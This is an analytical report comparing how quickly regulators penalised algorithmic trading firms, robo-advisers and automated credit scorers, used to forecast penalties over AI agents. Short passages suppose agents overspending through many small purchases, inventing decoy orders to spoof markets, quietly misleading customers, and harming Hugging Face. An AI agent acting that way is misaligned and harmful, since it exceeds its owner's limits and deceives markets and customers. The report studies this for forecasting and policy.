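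### The earliest penalties

On 14 November 2007, SmartWB, an algorithm that the bank Credit Suisse used to trade for itself, sent the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) hundreds of thousands of requests to change orders it had never placed. The messages froze the queue for 975 securities, and five trading posts closed late. The Trade's *NYSE raps Credit Suisse over rogue prop desk algo* reports that a trader had altered the program without a supervisor's approval. The bank didn't know its messages were being rejected until the exchange told it the next day. The NYSE fined Credit Suisse $150,000 for failing to supervise the algorithm's development and monitor its operation. Mondo Visione's *NYSE Regulation Announces Monthly Disciplinary Actions For January 2010* (2010) dates the announcement to 13 January 2010, 26 months after the malfunction. There may have been an earlier, smaller fine, since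 minor disciplinary notices are easy to miss.

A better-known penalty followed on 13 September 2010, when the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, fined Trillium Brokerage Services $1 million for layering. A trader who layers enters a series of orders he doesn't want filled, to make buying or selling interest look heavier than it is. He cancels them once the price has moved and his real order on the other side has been filled. Trillium's traders had obtained better prices this way about 46,000 times. The sanctions came to nearly $2.3 million, including fines on individuals and the profits they and the firm had to give up, according to the FINRA release in Mondo Visione's *FINRA Sanctions Trillium Brokerage Services, LLC* (2010). The conduct had lasted three months around the start of 2007, according to Barr's *Fast-trading firm hit with big fine*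 (2010), so the penalty came about three and a half years later.

FINRA called Trillium's strategy high-frequency trading but found that nine human traders had entered the deceptive orders, so the case is weaker evidence about software than its reputation suggests.

On 7 October 2009 the automated trading system of Infinium Capital Management, a Chicago firm, entered orders by mistake. Managers told traders to disable the faulty function but did nothing more to fix or disable it themselves. On 28 October it malfunctioned again and sold 6,958 stock-index futures in seven seconds. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) describes both failures and a fine of $500,000. CME Group, which runs the exchanges involved, relied on a general rule that members must "diligently supervise" their employees and agents, and on another against acts detrimental to the exchange.

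A second CME Group notice describes a $350,000 fine against Infinium over an algorithm that tried to buy 6,767 crude oil contracts in about three seconds on 3 February 2010. Infinium's protocol called for six to eight weeks of testing on past data, but this program had received one to two hours because its author had finished the final version the night before. Two automatic limits should have stopped it. One capped the size of each order, but the program ordered one contract at a time. The other capped the total position, but it was set for a different product because someone had configured the strategy the wrong way round. An AI agent could similarly overspend through many small purchases if its spending limit applied to each purchase and not to the total.

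Both Infinium fines took effect on 25 November 2011, about two years after the events. CME Group also brought a disciplinary case against the employee who had written the oil algorithm and was "live-testing" it. In another CME Group case, a trader blamed the outside firm that had developed his software. The flaw was in that software, but the trader, who had deployed it, still paid $12,000 for not monitoring his price quotes.

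The Credit Suisse and Infinium cases fit the expectation that bodies with access to records will win early, using old rules that don't require intent. They are a weak test of it, because an exchange makes its own rules for members and already holds the order data. They also can't show whether private claimants had sued first.

### Proving intent when a program placed the orders

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, banned "spoofing" in futures markets. Spoofing means placing a bid or offer with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can trade on it. The ban took effect on 16 July 2011. On 8 August, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader who owned Panther Energy Trading, began running a program that placed such orders.

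The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2013) reconstructs one cycle of Coscia's trading in oil futures. The FCA, Britain's markets regulator, had jurisdiction because he traded on a London exchange. The best available prices were 115.86 to sell and 115.88 to buy. Coscia's program placed an order to buy 17 lots at 115.86. Within a quarter of a second it also placed orders to sell 122, 85 and 54 lots at falling prices. Other traders, many of them using algorithms, took this for heavy supply and sold to him at 115.86. The program then cancelled all three large orders and repeated the process in reverse to sell his 17 lots at 115.88. He made $340 in well under a second. He repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times across many markets and earned about $1.4 million in ten weeks.

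The FCA fined Coscia $903,176 on 3 July 2013, in what it called its first action against a high-frequency trader. Nineteen days later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, announced its first case under the Dodd-Frank ban. The CFTC (2013) ordered Coscia and Panther to pay a $1.4 million penalty and give up $1.4 million in profits, and barred them from trading for a year. CME Group fined them a further $800,000 the same day. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for a much longer trading ban in his *Concurring Statement* (2013).

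Prosecutors took longer and did not secure Coscia's indictment until 1 October 2014. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *High-Frequency Trader Convicted of Disrupting Commodity Futures Market*, a Chicago jury deliberated for about an hour on 3 November 2015 and convicted him on all 12 counts. He received three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 7 August 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) cites charges against eight more people in January 2018. The same appeals court decided another spoofing appeal in August 2025, in an opinion by Judge Kirsch.

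Coscia had a serious defence. High-frequency traders cancel about 98% of their orders, so a cancellation is weak evidence of wrongdoing. His orders were also real, and anyone quick enough could have accepted them. Although a program placed all of the large orders, the prosecution had to show that Coscia already intended to cancel them when they were placed.

The best evidence was the program's design. Jeremiah Park, the programmer Coscia hired, testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeals court's opinion, describes three conditions under which the program cancelled the large orders: when a set number of milliseconds had passed, when the small order was completely filled, or when any part of a large order was filled. The last is the most damaging, because a trader who really wants to sell 122 lots doesn't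 withdraw the offer as soon as somebody buys a few. When investigators asked Coscia about this difference between large and small orders, he answered that it was "just how it was programmed". His answer comes close to the autonomy defence, and it failed because he had commissioned the program.

The trading statistics supported Park's testimony. On the Chicago exchange, other traders accepted 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The judges stressed that no single fact proved the case. But at oral argument, Judge Ripple had singled out Park's testimony as critical, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

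The civil authorities had less to prove than criminal prosecutors. The law firm Reed Smith (2013) noted that the CFTC required some intent to cancel orders, but no intent to manipulate the market. CME Group (2013) inferred Coscia's intent from the imbalance between his large and small orders, the share of orders he cancelled and how briefly they stayed open. An insider's testimony may therefore matter most in criminal trials, where the standard of proof is higher.

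Staff e-mails were also evidence in a case against Athena Capital Research. From June to December 2009, an Athena algorithm called Gravy made bursts of trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day to push closing prices in the firm's favour. Athena's staff called this "owning the game". The Securities and Exchange Commission (2014), or SEC, which regulates American share trading, settled with the firm for $1 million on 16 October 2014. This was the SEC's own first high-frequency manipulation case, although the SEC announced it simply as the first. FINRA had used similar words about Trillium four years earlier, and the CFTC had issued its order against Coscia more than a year earlier. A forecast that didn't name the authority could have resolved on any of the three dates.

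This method of proof would work against someone who tells an AI agent to place decoy orders. It might work better than it did against Coscia, because a log could preserve the instruction word for word. It would be much less useful if the owner only asked for profit and the agent came up with the decoys itself, because no programmer would have written the three conditions and nobody could testify to what they were for.

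### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, behaved in a way nobody at the firm wanted. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An older function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

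In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join an NYSE programme for small investors. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on the eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error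 results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that this nearly bankrupted the firm.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent it. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent employees 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

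### What the Market Access Rule required

The SEC acted under its Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. These brokers must have documented controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders outside set limits on price or size. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule. The main obligations applied from 14 July 2011, and the rest from 30 November.

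Knight had some controls, but the SEC found gaps where they would have mattered. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in, and it had no procedure for shutting the router down when it malfunctioned. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to any system that could block an order. The main monitoring tool relied on a person to watch the screen and know the limits, which the tool didn't display. Knight also had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

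The SEC also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

None of these findings depended on what anyone at Knight had intended. The SEC called the violations "willful", but explained in its order that this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, when the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an innocent drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

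On 16 October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm.

The NYSE and CME Group had punished malfunctions under general duties to supervise, so a penalty of this kind didn't require a specific rule. But the Market Access Rule gave the SEC a list of controls to look for. American law has no comparable list for most companies that deploy AI agents.

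### Three clocks

Algorithmic trading has no obvious start date, so the table measures the adoption lag from 2003, which gives a minimum. Firms were using automated routers by then at the latest, because Knight had already retired Power Peg. A start date in the 1980s would be just as defensible, because official inquiries into the crash of October 1987 were already examining computerised "program trading". The incident lag runs from the end of the conduct or malfunction.

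| Case | Legal step and date | Adoption lag (at least about) | Rule lag | Incident lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | NYSE fine, January 2010 | 7 years | Older general rules | 26 months |
| Trillium | FINRA fine, September 2010 | 7 years | Older general rules | About 43 months |
| Infinium | CME Group fines, November 2011 | 8 years | Older general rules | 22 and 25 months |
| Panther and Coscia | CFTC order, July 2013 | 10 years | 24 months | 21 months |
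| Knight | SEC settlement, October 2013 | 10 years | 27 months | 14 months |
| Coscia, prosecution | Indictment, October 2014 | 11 years | 38 months | 35 months |
| Coscia, prosecution | Conviction, November 2015 | 12 years | 52 months | 48 months |
| Athena | SEC settlement, October 2014 | 11 years | 72 years (fraud rule of 1942) | 58 months |

Knight's settlement can therefore be used to argue that the law is slow or that it is fast, depending on the starting date. It came about 26 years after the 1987 crash, at least a decade after firms began using automated routers, 27 months after the rule began to apply, and a little over 14 months after the accident.

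The adoption lag is the least useful of the three for forecasting because its start date is so uncertain. The rule lag is useless when an authority relies on an old law, as in the Athena case, and most authorities are likely to do that with agents at first.

For new rules, it helps to split the rule lag into the wait for a violation and the time the authority took to deal with it. The two rule lags here are similar mostly by coincidence. Knight's accident happened more than 12 months after the rule began to apply, and the SEC then took 14 months to deal with it. Coscia began spoofing 23 days after the ban took effect, so detecting, investigating and settling the case took nearly all of the 24 months.

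The median of the six incident lags is about two years, leaving out the criminal case and counting Infinium from its last malfunction. The lags measure the time to a penalty, not to a complaint. The CFTC, for example, filed and settled its case on the same day, and the public record shows little of the earlier investigation. The fair comparison is therefore with the time to any fine or settlement over the Hugging Face breach, not with the nonprofit's suit against OpenAI, which came less than three months after the breach.

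Knight's penalty, at 14 months, was probably among the fastest, because the whole market could see what had happened and the firm had little to dispute. Later cases were no quicker. CME Group took 34 months to fine Credit Suisse $150,000 over a 2012 malfunction caused by a supplier's bad data (CME Group, 2014). In 2019 FINRA and several exchanges fined the same bank $6.5 million, partly under the Market Access Rule, for failings between 2010 and 2014.

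### How far the comparison holds

Trading firms were much easier to police than most companies that use AI agents. A supermarket chain needs no licence to run a purchasing agent, but Coscia had been a registered trader since 1988, and a broker can't do business without its registration. The registration requirement gives an authority strong leverage over a firm and gives the firm a good reason to settle.

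The trading records were also unusually good. Exchanges log every order to the millisecond under a user ID, and CME Group punished both Infinium and Coscia for letting people use someone else's ID. The FCA could reconstruct a $340 trade step by step almost two years later. With AI agents, a website's operator may not know that a visitor is an agent, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over labelling Perplexity's shopping assistant showed. The company running the agent may have full logs, but usually no rule requires it to keep them in a standard form or hand them to anyone.

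Trading also had people whose job was to look for misconduct. NASDAQ's surveillance department referred Trillium to FINRA, and a monitoring tool at the London exchange picked out Coscia's pattern. But surveillance didn't guarantee a quick penalty. InvestmentNews' *Credit Suisse censured, fined $6.5 million over trading supervision* reports that trading by the bank's clients set off more than 50,000 alerts between 2010 and 2014, years before the fine.

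These differences should make penalties over agents slower to arrive than they were in algorithmic trading, especially for harm that nobody notices at the time. If an agent quietly misled customers, as Coscia's program misled other traders, there might never be a case. The extra delay should be shorter for conspicuous accidents like Knight's, because the victims know something has happened to them.

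Private lawsuits over AI agents could well come faster than they did in algorithmic trading. One firm that traded against Coscia lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. A victim whose servers are broken into or whose account is emptied by an agent loses more and has a better reason to sue.

The two-year figure is a more reasonable starting point for forecasting a penalty on a large developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, than for one on a shop or a small software firm that deploys an agent. The large developers are few and well known, they hold detailed logs, and in Europe they have a dedicated supervisor in the AI Office.

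## Robo-advice and automated credit decisions: how long the first penalties took

Robo-advice is automated investment management for retail customers, who fill in an online questionnaire about their income, goals and tolerance for losses. Software then chooses a portfolio and trades to maintain it. In automated credit decisions, software decides whether to lend to an applicant and at what interest rate. Both resemble consumer AI agents more than algorithmic trading does, because the people harmed are ordinary customers who usually can't see what the software did.

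### The first robo-advice penalties

Betterment opened to the public in 2010. Wealthfront registered with the SEC under another name in 2008 and moved to automated portfolios at the end of 2011. These two companies made robo-advice popular, but it may have begun about ten years before Betterment opened. In November 2021, SEC examiners wrote that advisers had been offering automated digital advice for more than two decades, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021).

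On 23 February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers* explains that the staff regarded them as fiduciaries, which have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. The guidance covered disclosure, compliance programmes and suitability (whether the advice fits the client). It explained existing duties without adding new ones.

The SEC (2018) announced its first actions against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018, settling with Wealthfront and a much smaller firm, Hedgeable. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

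Wealthfront's case was mainly about tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells investments that have fallen in value so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains. The client can lose that benefit for the year if any of their accounts buys the same investment, or a nearly identical one, within 30 days (a wash sale). From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all the accounts it managed for them to avoid wash sales. The SEC found in its order, *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), that nobody had programmed the software to do so. At least 31% of the accounts in the programme had wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested between 2014 and 2016. Wealthfront had also retweeted clients' praise and paid bloggers about $97,000 for referrals without the required disclosures. The company, which managed more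 than $11 billion, paid a $250,000 penalty.

The SEC compared a sentence in a white paper with what the code did. It didn't have to show that tax-loss harvesting was a bad strategy or that the software chose the wrong investments. One of the provisions it used, Section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, requires only negligence.

Hedgeable paid $80,000 over its advertising. It had compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors but counted less than 4% of its own accounts, and those had done better than average. Its figures for the competitors didn't come from their actual trading models. Hedgeable had already stopped managing money, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*, so it probably had little reason to fight.

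### Larger settlements, and an older case

The SEC had brought at least five more cases against robo-advisers by March 2026. In one, the SEC (2021) charged SoFi Wealth with breaching its duty to clients when it moved about 20,000 accounts out of other companies' funds into two new funds sponsored by its parent company. In another, the SEC (2022) found that Wahed Invest had promised to rebalance clients' accounts periodically but never did. Wahed had also advertised funds of its own that didn't exist.

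The largest case was against three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab, which paid $187 million in June 2022. Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but held part of each portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own analyses showed that, for the same amount of risk, the cash would leave clients with less money in most market conditions. Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash, but the SEC's head of enforcement said it was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

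The Schwab case came closest to a complaint about the quality of the advice, since the portfolios were worse for clients than they needed to be. But the SEC charged Schwab with failing to tell clients about the cash in them, and didn't claim that holding it was prohibited. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) concerns a similar product, with 30% of each portfolio in cash. Ally paid $500,000 and, according to American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions*, must correct its marketing but can leave the product unchanged.

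Betterment's case involved software faults. The SEC (2023) found that between 2016 and 2019 the company changed how often its tax-loss harvesting software scanned accounts, left in place a programming constraint that affected some clients, and made two coding errors that stopped the software from harvesting some losses. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Here too, the main charge was that Betterment had misdescribed the service, and the penalty was $9 million.

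These cases don't show that regulators start with tiny penalties and work up, because an older case ended in a much larger payment. In February 2011 AXA Rosenberg, an institutional money manager rather than a robo-adviser, agreed to pay $242 million over an error in its investment model. CBS News' *AXA Rosenberg Paying $242M To Settle Case On Code* reports that the error entered the model in April 2007 and disabled a key part of its risk management. Senior managers found out, told others to keep quiet and didn't fix it. The SEC estimated the damage at about $217 million across more than 600 client portfolios.

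AXA Rosenberg settled almost eight years before Wealthfront. It paid a $25 million fine, a hundred times Wealthfront's, and another $217 million to investors to cover their losses. The size of a penalty seems to depend on how much clients lost or the firm gained, not on how new the technology is. Ally's case, fifteen years after AXA Rosenberg's, supports this, because the SEC made no finding of harm and the penalty was small. But AXA Rosenberg's managers got into trouble for hiding the error, so it is hard to say what the SEC would have done if they had told clients about it the same week.

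### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first explicit AI cases against investment advisers, according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024). The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' data to predict which companies would do well, although it had no such capability. It also found that Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

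The SEC punished these firms for claiming to use AI they didn't have, as the FTC later did in several of its marketing cases. A 2022 prediction of "the first SEC penalty involving AI at an investment adviser" would have resolved in March 2024, but that outcome doesn't show how the SEC treats a working system that causes harm.

Both cases rested partly on the SEC's new Marketing Rule, which advisers had to follow from 4 November 2022. The first penalty under that rule came on 21 August 2023, against the investment app Titan, which had advertised an extraordinary hypothetical return. The rule lag was just over nine months, a third of the time the SEC took to penalise Knight Capital under the Market Access Rule. Adverts are public, so the SEC could find the violation without waiting for an accident.

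### Credit scoring before AI

A credit score predicts how likely a borrower is to miss payments. The lender or its supplier studies past borrowers, works out which characteristics were associated with missed payments, and assigns points to each. The lender then refuses applicants whose total falls below a cut-off. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, sold its first scoring system in 1958.

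Two duties under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), in force since 1975, have shaped most of the American cases. First, a lender that turns somebody down must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and saying that the score was too low isn't enough. Second, a lender must not discriminate. Regulators have long taken this to include disparate impact, the theory behind the Workday case, in which a neutral rule burdens one group more than another. A lender can defend such a rule by showing a legitimate business need for it, but the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that would work as well.

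One of the earliest federal actions over a scoring system was against Amoco, an oil company that issued its own credit cards. Its computerised system weighed 38 factors, including a rating for the applicant's ZIP code based on Amoco's past experience there. In April 1980 Amoco agreed to pay $200,000 to settle federal charges that concerned, among other things, the effect of those ratings on Black applicants. The settlement came 37 months after the ban on racial discrimination in lending took effect.

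A private claimant, Cherry, challenged the same practice and lost. She was a white woman living in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, and Amoco had refused her a credit card partly because of where she lived. A federal court allowed her to sue in 1979, but in 1980 it ruled for Amoco because she hadn't proved that the ZIP-code ratings disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The government got a settlement, so it never had to prove its statistics in court. This fits the expectation that public bodies will win early, although one pair of cases is weak evidence.

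Later cases often focused on the people using the software. In 1999 Deposit Guaranty National Bank, in Mississippi, settled with the Justice Department for $3 million over loan officers who could override the bank's credit scores. The government alleged that, as a result, Black applicants fared much worse than similar white applicants. Compared with the scores, the officers' decisions looked arbitrary.

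### Finland's ruling on a scoring method

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a rural part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. Svea Ekonomi, a finance company, refused him. It first told him that it didn't have to justify the decision, then that it had relied on a statistical score. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he had no record of missed payments, so the company scored him by his age, sex, first language and place of residence, without looking at his income. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

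He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to a national tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal ruled that the scoring method itself involved multiple discrimination and prohibited Svea from continuing the practice. Svea had argued that no outside body should set its lending criteria. It announced an appeal but never filed one.

The tribunal backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000, which Svea would have to pay only if it disobeyed, so it shouldn't count in a forecast of "the first fine for automated credit discrimination". Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the ombudsman called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting. That may be true of Finland or even Europe, but Cherry had litigated the issue in Atlanta 38 years earlier.

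A separate order followed about a year later, when the GDPR had applied for only about eleven months. Finland's data-protection ombudsman required Svea to change how it assessed applicants and to explain the logic of its automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The ombudsman also rejected Svea's upper age limit for borrowers, since age alone doesn't show whether somebody can repay.

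### SCHUFA and who makes the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, supplies scores but doesn't lend, so it argued that the banks made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with somebody. The GDPR allows such decisions only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards.

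SCHUFA's argument resembles the one Workday is making in California, that a vendor whose software scores people doesn't decide anything. The European court found that accepting this argument would leave applicants unable to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau wouldn't have to. The same reasoning could make an agent's developer answerable where the deployer simply accepts the agent's recommendations. It is a weaker guide to liability for damages, which wasn't at issue.

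The ruling came five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply and imposed no penalty. In February 2025 the same court decided a case about an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Berlin's data-protection authority had already fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 for failing to explain why its software had rejected a credit-card application, and Hamburg's fined another financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for similar failures.

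### Earnest and AI underwriting

On 10 July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which contains the settlement, describes in unusual detail how automated lending can go wrong, though Earnest denies the allegations.

Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models raised or lowered applicants' scores based on the average loan default rate among their college's former students. Two applicants with the same income and clean record could get different scores. According to the attorney general, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. Earnest's staff had chosen both the default-rate input and the green-card rule, and neither depended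 on sophisticated AI.

The allegations about reasons for refusal are probably more relevant to agents. Employees who rejected an applicant had to choose the reason from a drop-down menu, but the menu left out some of the education-related factors that the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, and when it failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the software had rejected the applicant without being able to see how it reached the decision. The attorney general also objected that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires yearly tests and records of every automated decision.

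Metrey's *No AI Law?* (2025) points out that Massachusetts used its general consumer-protection statute and federal lending law. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* places the case among state actions that followed a retreat by federal enforcers. The retreat went further in November 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its ECOA rules. States that want to bring another case like the one against Earnest will probably have to rely more on their own laws.

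### The same three lags

In the table, the adoption lag starts in 2010 for robo-advice and in 1958 for credit scoring. The incident lag starts when the conduct ended, as it does for algorithmic trading.

| Case | Legal step and date | Adoption lag (about) | Rule lag | Incident lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoco | Federal settlement, April 1980 | 22 years | 37 months | Unclear |
| AXA Rosenberg | SEC settlement, February 2011 | No clear start | Older general rules | About 10 months after it told clients |
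| Svea Ekonomi | Tribunal order, March 2018 | 60 years | 38 months | 32 months |
| Hedgeable | SEC settlement, December 2018 | 8 years | Older general rules | 20 months |
| Wealthfront | SEC settlement, December 2018 | 8 years | Older general rules | 31 months |
| Apple Card | Inquiry closed, March 2021 | 63 years | No action | No action |
| SoFi Wealth | SEC settlement, August 2021 | 11 years | Older general rules | 28 months |
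| Wahed | SEC settlement, February 2022 | 12 years | Older general rules | About 31 months |
| Schwab | SEC settlement, June 2022 | 12 years | Older general rules | 43 months |
| Betterment | SEC settlement, April 2023 | 13 years | Older general rules | 40 to 51 months |
| SCHUFA | EU court ruling, December 2023 | 65 years | 66 months | More than 3 years |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | SEC settlements, March 2024 | No clear start | 16 months (Marketing Rule) | Under 15 months |
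| Earnest | State settlement, July 2025 | 67 years | Older general rules | 24 months (immigration rule) to 94 months (college default rates) |
| Ally | SEC settlement, March 2026 | 16 years | Older general rules | 7 months |

The SEC penalized Wealthfront under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and the company's false statement about wash sales had ended nine months before the February 2017 guidance came out. The 22 months between that guidance and the penalty are therefore not a rule lag.

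The typical incident lag for the robo-advisers is about two and a half years, slightly longer than in algorithmic trading. This measure can be misleading. Ally's lag was only seven months because it didn't correct its disclosure until August 2025, when the failure had lasted almost six years. Measured from the start of the conduct, Ally's case took 78 months and Wealthfront's 74. A trading accident like Knight Capital's is obvious within the hour, but a customer can hold a robo-advice account for years without learning that the software isn't doing what the company promised. If an AI agent is quietly misleading customers today, the time from the start of the conduct is the better guide to when a regulator will penalise its owner.

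### Inquiries that ended without a penalty

Lists of penalties leave out the inquiries that ended without one. The best documented of these concerned the Apple Card, which Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry within days.

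The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found neither deliberate discrimination against women nor a disparate impact on them. Many of the complainants had assumed that spouses who share their finances would get the same terms, but lenders may consider each person's own credit history. The department did criticise the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. In October 2024 a federal regulator ordered Apple and Goldman to pay more than $89 million over the card, mostly for mishandling customers' transaction disputes. Someone who bet in 2019 on a penalty "over the Apple Card" might therefore have won, even though the penalty was unrelated to the algorithm.

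New York published its findings because the accusation was famous, but most authorities close inquiries without a public announcement. Some SEC investigations into how advisers handle clients' cash have ended without charges, and Bressler's *A Tale of Two Issues of Disclosure* (2026) identifies them only from public filings. There is no count of the inquiries that left no public record.

The SEC's routine examinations suggest that most faults a regulator finds never lead to a penalty. In 2021 the SEC reported that almost every adviser it had examined for electronic advice had received a deficiency letter, which lists problems for the firm to fix, but only a handful of robo-advisers have ever paid a penalty. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic and the Commission's questions to them are more serious than a routine examination, so penalties should be more likely there. Still, a forecaster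 who looked only at settled cases would greatly overestimate the odds.

### Why disclosure cases came first

Nearly all the robo-advice cases were settled cases about disclosure or process, and several were small. One explanation is that customers can't judge an algorithm, so a false description of it may be the only fault anybody notices. Another is that agencies choose cases they can win with few resources, and a false statement is easier to prove than a bad investment strategy.

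Cases against human advisers look similar to those against robo-advisers, which suggests that the technology was not the main cause. Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review* (2025) calls Marketing Rule violations a perennial focus of SEC enforcement against investment advisers in general. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* finds that, under the SEC's present chair, all but one of its cases over breach of fiduciary duty have been about undisclosed conflicts of interest.

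The 2021 examinations also count against the technological explanation. According to BCLP's *The SEC Declares "You All Fail"* (2021), examiners found faults including poor portfolio management and advice that wasn't in each client's best interest. The SEC therefore knew about problems with the advice itself and still built its public cases on disclosure. It may have had good reasons, since a deficiency letter isn't proof of a violation, and a firm negotiating a settlement would much rather accept a finding about how it described its product than one about the product's quality.

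The credit cases suggest that the law matters at least as much as the agency's preferences. Svea and Amoco faced action over the scoring method, and Earnest did in part, because discrimination law can make the result of a decision unlawful even if the lender describes it honestly. Investment law mostly allows an adviser to offer a mediocre product if it tells clients the truth. Most uses of AI agents are closer to investment advice. No general rule forbids a company from selling a purchasing agent that shops badly, but a hiring or lending agent that rejects too many people from one group could lead to a case over its conduct straight away.

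Many of these disclosure cases were also partly about conduct. Wealthfront's statement was false because its software didn't do what the company said it did, and Betterment's was false because of bugs. One of the first penalties involving an AI agent is likely to be of this kind. Agents make such cases easier to bring in one way, because their behaviour varies between runs and a single log can disprove a promise like the one in Brook's imagined advert.

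## Self-driving cars and new digital laws: first suits and first penalties

Most of the people harmed in the finance cases were customers or other traders who lost money. A self-driving car can injure a stranger who never agreed to use it, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The financial regulators also relied mostly on old statutes, so this section uses several recent digital laws to show how long an authority takes to impose its first penalty under a new law.

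### Driver assistance and full automation

Engineers grade automated driving in levels. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must always watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, distinguishes between the two kinds in its crash-reporting order of June 2021. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise summarises that order.

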